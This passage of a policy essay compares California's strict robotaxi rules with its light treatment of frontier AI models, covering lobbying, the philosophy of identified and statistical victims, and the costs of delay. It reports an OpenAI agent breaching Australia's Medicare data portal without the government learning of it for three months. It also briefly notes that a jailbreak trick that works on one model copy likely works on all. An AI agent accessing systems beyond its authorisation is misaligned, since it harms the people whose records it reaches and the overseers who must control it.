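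Wiener thinks the lack of experience is a reason to act early. Regulators can learn from small robotaxi failures, as the DMV did when Waymo's software update failed to keep its cars out of construction zones. They might not get a second chance after a frontier AI catastrophe. He argues that this inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is, but also warns that careless precaution can create new catastrophic risks. A rule might do that if it slowed a careful developer but not a reckless one.

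It is easier to document lobbying than to measure its effect. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Companies also draft legislation. In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than before.

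This kind of money should matter most on issues that decide few people's votes. A legislator who opposes a popular safety standard loses little if only one voter in a hundred cares enough to switch, and she may avoid an expensive campaign against her.

But lobbying can't fully explain why frontier models face lighter rules than robotaxis. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google, which develops Gemini, and it faces strict rules for its cars and light ones for its models in the same state. Leading technology companies also wanted relief from state AI rules, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years.

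Competition with China explains even less of the contrast. Opponents of AI rules often argue that delay would let Chinese developers catch up, which may well make Congress cautious about regulating. Supporters of automated vehicles make the same argument about Chinese carmakers and robotaxis. This argument could help explain why federal rules are light for both technologies, but not why California treats them so differently. Voters don't seem to find it decisive, since many of Quinnipiac's respondents supported safety standards even if they slowed development.

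The lack of an existing agency best fits the contrast between automated vehicles and frontier AI. California's legislature could give the DMV another kind of permit to issue for automated vehicles. No existing agency licensed software, so all three federal proposals would have to create a regulator first.

This explanation is incomplete, because legislators decide which agencies exist. California required permits for automated vehicles before one had killed anybody, so its legislature was able to prepare for a danger that had no victims yet. For frontier models, it had to create a new institution to address a risk that experts disagree about, despite organized opposition and little demand from voters. Bias may have made this harder, but all of these obstacles could exist without it.

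### The Medicare breach

An incident can test whether a government needs an identified victim before it reacts. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

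The planned crackdown was a change of direction. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government had chosen to rely mainly on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that it had proposed the year before. An incident with minor effects and no known individual victim apparently prompted the change, after years of abstract warnings had failed to. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Kates's flood plains, where people treat a small loss as the worst that can happen.

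But other features of the breach could also provoke a government. It involved health records, which people consider private, and an easily identified foreign company. The three-month delay in reporting it may have mattered as much as the intrusion. California suspended Cruise partly because the company had not told officials what its car did, and most governments would be angry about three months of silence after a breach of a public system, whether the intruder was a human or a machine.

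Australia had already reacted quickly to data breaches that did not involve AI. In September 2022 the telecommunications company Optus disclosed that hackers had taken the personal data of nearly 10 million customers, and a breach at the health insurer Medibank followed. Before the end of November, Parliament raised the maximum penalty for serious privacy violations from about A$2 million to at least A$50 million, though most of the people affected by the breaches were strangers to every legislator who voted for the increase.

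That law increased an existing penalty, which is much simpler than deciding how to supervise AI agents. In November 2026, two months after the government learned what had happened in the Medicare breach, the crackdown was still a plan. California's DMV could restrict Waymo's permit, and it took the company's driverless cars off the freeways within six days of the incident on Highway 101.

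## Whether harsher judgement of machines can be justified

People who blame a machine more than a human for the same crash may be acting on anger and still be right. An experiment can show that the anger exists, but not whether a machine's crash deserves a stronger response. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have offered several reasons why it might. Each reason must rest on a real difference between machines and human drivers, and it must justify the specific response. A reason to order a repair, for example, may not be a reason to demand that machines be five or a hundred times as safe as people.

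### One driver in every car

A human driver's mistake is evidence mainly about that driver. A robotaxi company runs the same software in all its cars, so if one car makes a mistake, others will probably repeat it in the same conditions. One robotaxi crash can therefore be evidence of much more future harm than one crash by a human driver.

The same fault causes more crashes in an automated fleet than in one human driver because the fleet drives more miles. Suppose a crash reveals a fault that raises the rate of serious crashes from one to ten per 100 million miles. A person with this fault who drives 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average, would have about 0.0012 extra serious crashes a year. A fleet with the same fault that drives 100 million miles a year would have nine, about 7,400 times as many.

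Shared software can also fail in many cars at once. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, and William Widen, a law professor, give the examples of a defective update and a power outage that disables traffic signals. They warn that a good safety record may not predict such failures, because forecasts usually assume that crashes happen independently.

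This is a good reason for urgency only when a crash reveals a fault in the software. In Dallas an SUV threw a man into a Waymo, and that crash is no evidence of how other Waymos will drive.

This argument also supports temporary restrictions better than permanent ones. A company can fix a fault in all its cars by updating their software, which isn't possible for human faults such as drunk driving. In *Robophobia*, Woods counts this as a reason to tolerate more mistakes from machines. The DMV's freeway order is a temporary restriction of this kind, because it ends once Waymo proves that its repair works. But Waymo's first repair failed, so a regulator can't assume that the next one will work.

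Nobody has settled how to count mistakes when the same software drives thousands of cars. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, raises this question about license points. A Californian can lose a license after four points in a year, which for an average driver is roughly one minor violation every 3,400 miles. Applying the four-point limit to a whole fleet would force the state to shut down almost any fleet, but applying the same rate per mile would allow nearly 30,000 violations a year from a fleet that drives 100 million miles. Koopman doesn't propose a number, but he rejects waiting for a catastrophe before acting on reckless driving.

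### Small accidents as warnings

A train wreck can kill many people without alarming the wider public, because people think they understand trains. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, contrasted this with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory, which can cause an enormous reaction if people see it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but led to stricter rules, public opposition and heavy costs for the whole nuclear industry.

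Reacting more strongly to an accident when the technology is new can be reasonable. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a new kind of plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, but allow a 1% chance that they have misunderstood it and the true figure is 1 in 10. If an accident happens in the first year, they should now think there is about a 50% chance that they misunderstood the plant. One more accident with a familiar technology with a well-known accident rate would hardly change the estimate, however many people it killed.

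Mistakes that no person would make are especially informative about what a machine lacks. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman lists five ways the Cruise robotaxi could have done better when it ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her in San Francisco in 2023. For instance, it had accelerated toward her while she was in a crosswalk, as had the human driver beside it. Koopman expects people to find the dragging hardest to forgive, because any reasonable driver would have remembered running over someone seconds earlier. The dragging was also the best evidence that the software lacked something every human driver has.

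However, Slovic was describing how people react, and people can mistake an accident for a warning. The rear-end collision in Denver revealed nothing new, although KitKat's death did reveal a gap in Waymo's software. Koopman expects people to ask of each crash whether they would have avoided it themselves. Someone could answer that correctly every time and still be wrong about which driver is safer overall, because the question leaves out the crashes a robotaxi prevents.

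Acting on a real warning can also do harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Germany closed many of its reactors early. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that pollution from the fossil fuel plants replacing the reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. A warning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a regulator also needs to know what people will use instead before shutting something down.

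### The company's choice

A company chooses its design months in advance, with engineers and test data, and makes money from the result, whereas a driver who glances at a phone makes a bad choice in a moment. A dollar of punishment may also prevent more harm when a company pays it, because the company responds by changing every car it runs, while a distracted driver is probably not thinking about penalties at all.

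In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, let them roll slowly through stop signs. Many people do the same on quiet streets, but Tesla had programmed its cars to do it. Philip Koopman told a House committee that companies had significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

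The argument supports penalties for careless choices, but it doesn't support punishing a careful company more than a careful driver, or awarding a victim more for the same injury when a machine caused it, as some of Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges did.

Heavy penalties can also discourage a good product. If a fleet causes 50 deaths where human drivers would have caused 100, its owner can face 50 lawsuits, but nobody pays it for the 50 deaths it prevented. Careless human drivers often pay far less than the cost of the harm they do. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for one person's death or injury, while a company that tests or deploys automated vehicles must show that it can pay $5 million. Part of the apparent harshness toward machines therefore comes from leniency toward human drivers, and a state could reduce the gap by requiring more of them.

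Woods accepts a different reason for being wary of companies. Even a machine that benefits everyone who uses it may give its owner too much power with too little accountability. That could justify limits on who controls robotaxis, but it isn't a reason to judge their crashes more harshly.

### Bystanders and the average

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, pedestrians and road workers haven't chosen to use it. One argument for harsher judgement is that benefits to other people don't entitle a company to put these bystanders at risk, and that a good average safety record doesn't excuse a particular negligent act.

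Koopman and Widen base their view of negligence on how the law treats people. Someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and 40 years of perfect driving don't excuse running a red light while drunk. They imagine a car whose manufacturer invites the owner to sleep while it drives. With the owner asleep, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A court would normally find a human driver negligent for breaking the traffic law. Koopman and Widen would apply the same rule to the software and hold the manufacturer responsible.

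This is an argument for equal treatment. It gives a reason not to excuse a machine because its record is good on average, but no reason to blame a machine *more* than a person who ran the same light.

The consent argument has a similar limit, because pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. If robotaxis injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, as Waymo reports, pedestrians have reason to prefer them. Lack of consent matters most when a machine increases someone's risk.

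In one of Koopman's thought experiments, automated vehicles replace all human drivers and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school crosswalk by a speeding car that ran a red light. In another, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple, from about 7,500 a year to 22,600. Total deaths fall in both cases, and Koopman thinks the public would rightly object. He would require machines to meet several minimum standards, including an average no worse than that of human drivers and no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. A car that failed one standard couldn't make up for it by exceeding another.

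Woods agrees that people might reasonably reject cars that reduced deaths overall but increased them for one group. But it is hard to decide which groups to compare. If a regulator checked 20 groups whose risk hadn't changed, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group appeared worse off. A strict rule could then keep a safer technology off the road because of a false alarm. Koopman's word "substantive" leaves room to ignore small increases, but he lets the people affected set the threshold.

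In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a critic who compares robotaxis with drug trials. A drug company can't defend a death in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is stronger than the critic makes it, because patients in a trial have agreed to take part, unlike people who share the road with robotaxis. But drug regulators approve medicines that harm some patients, once trials show that the benefits are greater. The comparison supports careful testing before wide use, but is less useful for deciding how to treat a fleet that already has a long record. Schneier found both the critic's argument and the case for saving lives compelling.

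### Risks concentrated on a few people

A regulator may also have to choose between a large risk to a few people and a small risk to many. Some philosophers hold that the few have a stronger claim to protection, even if the expected number of deaths is no greater. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects essays by philosophers, lawyers and others who disagree about this. The book is about the identifiable victim effect, which its editors believe leads societies to favor treatment over prevention. One contributor, Johann Frick, examines the choice between treatment and prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS.

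Frick is a contractualist, so he thinks an act is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains Frick's view through a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless the authorities choose one of three vaccines.

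| Vaccine | Result | Each child's chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing vaccine | Every child survives with one paralyzed leg | None |
| Lottery vaccine | About 1,000 children die, and nobody can predict which | 0.1% for every child |
| Selective vaccine | 1,000 children die, and the authorities know their names in advance | 100% for those children, none for the rest |

Frick ranks the lottery vaccine first, the paralyzing one second and the selective one third. He asks what would be best for a single child, Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralyzed leg 8, the lottery vaccine gives Ann an expected 9.99 (0.999 × 10), which is more than the 8 she would get from the paralyzing one. The same is true of every other child, so the authorities can tell each child that they chose what was best for that child. If they chose the selective vaccine, they couldn't say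 this to a child they knew it would fail. Philosophers call this approach *ex ante*, because it judges a choice by people's prospects beforehand. An *ex post* contractualist judges a choice by how people end up, and would choose the paralyzing vaccine because somebody dies under either of the others.

Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, similarly argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody, since it is fine to act in one person's expected interests and many dealings with a group are made up of such dealings with individuals. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from ordinary wrongs that have a particular victim, such as feeding you contaminated meat or ignoring your SOS. It is harder to say whom we wrong by neglecting a precaution when nobody could ever identify the person it would have saved.

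Rüger objects that ignorance shouldn't make a choice right. Suppose the authorities have tested the children and know that a vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has erased their names. Frick's view permits this vaccine, because each child again has a 0.1% chance of dying. If someone recovers the names, giving the vaccine becomes wrong on his view, although nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed.

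In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose which he shoots at. One box is made of ordinary glass, and shooting at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are made of heavy glass, which will stop the bullets but disfigure the hostages, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 when the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 when he shoots at the rest. Frick's view then implies that you should let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque.

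Other philosophers have found problems with both ex ante and ex post views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, agrees that ex ante views give weight to irrelevant facts about identity, but also thinks ex post views give the wrong answers about some risks that a whole society runs. He proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view explains many intuitions about public health but probably can't fit all of them. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, treats the question as one on which reasonable people can differ.

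The ex ante view gives only limited support to strict regulation of robotaxis. If the cars lower everybody's risk, Frick and Hare both have reason to allow them, even though somebody will certainly die in a robotaxi crash. The view supports a restriction when the risk falls on a few people. Suppose that allowing robotaxis on freeways would expose 100 road workers to an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death, while cutting the risk for a million passengers by 1 in a million each. This would cause 0.1 expected deaths and prevent one, so someone who adds up deaths would allow the cars. Someone who compares individual claims would protect the workers, because each worker's risk would rise by far more than each passenger's would fall.

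The view also doesn't help to justify restricting robotaxis because of a past victim, since a new restriction can't help that person. The people human drivers will kill are just as unidentified as the people robotaxis will kill. The injured person can instead claim compensation, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism has trouble explaining even that. If a robotaxi lowered a pedestrian's risk before hitting her, the company had already justified the risk to her, but most people would still expect it to pay.

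### What delay costs

Woods, a law professor, thinks the double standard is an error. He defines robophobia as a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman deciders, and says we tolerate enormous risk from people but almost none from machines. He thinks we should compare a machine's risks with those of the alternative. A measles vaccine carries some risk, but going without it is more dangerous. Pilots warned that computerized flight controls would cause new kinds of accidents, and they were right, but flying became much safer. Woods would consider making automation the default, so that robots received taxi licenses automatically and human drivers had to apply for special ones.

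*The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* presents a model for estimating the harm from delaying automated vehicles. In the model, the number of vehicles starts at 0.25% of its eventual level and doubles every year, reaching that level in nine or ten years. Starting a year later delays everything by about a year, so the total loss equals one year of benefits at full deployment. If the cars replaced all human driving in the United States and were five times as safe, they would prevent about 31,500 deaths a year at the 2024 toll, so a one-year delay would result in about that many additional deaths.

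That figure is based on the assumption that strict regulation delays the whole technology, but California's freeway order didn't do that. The harm from delay is a better objection to rules like Washington's, which apply to every company whether or not anyone has found a defect.

The benefits are also uncertain. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) gives qualified support to robotaxis displacing the personal car, partly because the fleets will be newer than other vehicles, which are over twelve years old on average. Any lives saved would matter, but some would be saved by better brakes and airbags, which human drivers could have too. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which automatic emergency braking accounts for the whole improvement and hides that the software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman adds that cheap rides could increase traffic. If deaths per mile fell by 10%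 and miles rose by 15%, total deaths would rise by 3.5%.

Woods goes further than comparing present records. He would consider allowing machines that are 20% worse than human drivers if they were likely to improve quickly. If they replaced driving that kills 1,000 people a year, they would cause 400 extra deaths in two years. If they then became twice as safe as people, they would prevent as many deaths within the next ten months. Koopman and Widen object that this puts people on the road today at risk for the benefit of people in the future. The 400 would die before any improvement, which might never come.

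Some of Woods's evidence for the double standard is weak. He cites Tesla's figures, which imply about one-seventh as many crashes per mile with Autopilot on as for the average American car. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, and Koopman and Widen note that the type of road alone changes the death rate in Pennsylvania by a factor of about five. They also cite Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on, after adjustment. Woods also repeats the police's early view that no driver could have avoided the Tempe crash, which the NTSB's findings contradict. He is still right to ask about the alternative, but answering that question requires a fair comparison.

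### Applying the arguments to frontier models

Almost all these reasons for strictness also apply to frontier models. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so a trick that gets one copy to help with a weapon will probably work on the others. A developer can correct a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one it has published for anyone to download. Even developers can't fully explain how their models produce an answer, so a small accident could reveal a lot about the model. Companies decide what to build and profit from it, and a catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI.

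The comparison that favors robotaxis also has no equivalent for frontier models. A robotaxi company can tell a pedestrian that its cars will lower her risk of being hit, because human drivers already endanger her. Frontier models might prevent some disasters, for example by speeding up vaccine research, but they don't replace an older technology that was causing the same kind of catastrophe more often.

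The philosophical argument is stronger for some AI catastrophes than for others. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. An American's chance of dying on the road in a year is about 1 in 8,600. If the yearly chance of extinction from AI were higher than that, each American would have a stronger claim to protection from AI than from all the cars on the road. But California's definition of a catastrophic risk also covers an event that kills just over 50 people. Even if such an event were certain to happen, each person's risk would be less than 1 in 6 million when spread over the whole country.

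Charities raise a different question, because donors choose whom to help instead of whom to endanger. The Effective Altruism Forum post *If contractualism then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) applies contractualism to that choice. A bed net can lower one child's risk much more than a donation to AI safety can lower anyone's. A commenter objected that this kind of contractualism, taken literally, demands even more of people than utilitarianism does.

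Someone who accepted these reasons for being strict with robotaxis would also be strict with frontier models. The reasons may justify California's treatment of Waymo, but they can't explain why the state asks so much less of frontier developers. Apart from politics, the most plausible explanations concern evidence. Regulators can count crashes and check whether a repair reduced them, and a car's data usually show what it did. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, investigators would have to work out how much the model had helped. Experts also disagree about how likely a frontier catastrophe is.

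These differences make it harder to write a good rule, but they don't reduce the danger. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that AI can't cause extinction, but thinks there is a 1% chance that experts who put the risk at 10% are right. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 0.1%, or about 340,000 expected deaths in the United States alone, more than eight times the number of people killed on its roads each year. She would need to be far more certain than that to ignore the danger.

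A weakness of this calculation is that anyone can use it to justify almost any precaution by imagining a bad enough disaster. The regulator also has to ask how much a rule would help. A rule that removed a thousandth of the danger would save about 340 expected American lives. Woods's warning about delay also applies, because nobody can use a prohibited model to help find a cure.

Uncertainty is a poor argument for either banning development indefinitely or leaving developers alone. California required permits for robotaxis before anyone could say whether they killed fewer people than human drivers. In early 2024, Koopman and Widen noted that each robotaxi company had driven perhaps one to three million miles, too few to tell when American drivers averaged one death per 74 million. The equivalent for frontier models would be outside testing, prompt incident reports, and the power to hold back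 a release while someone investigates a specific danger. If the danger turned out to be small, these measures would have taken some money and time, and the tests would have helped show that it was small.
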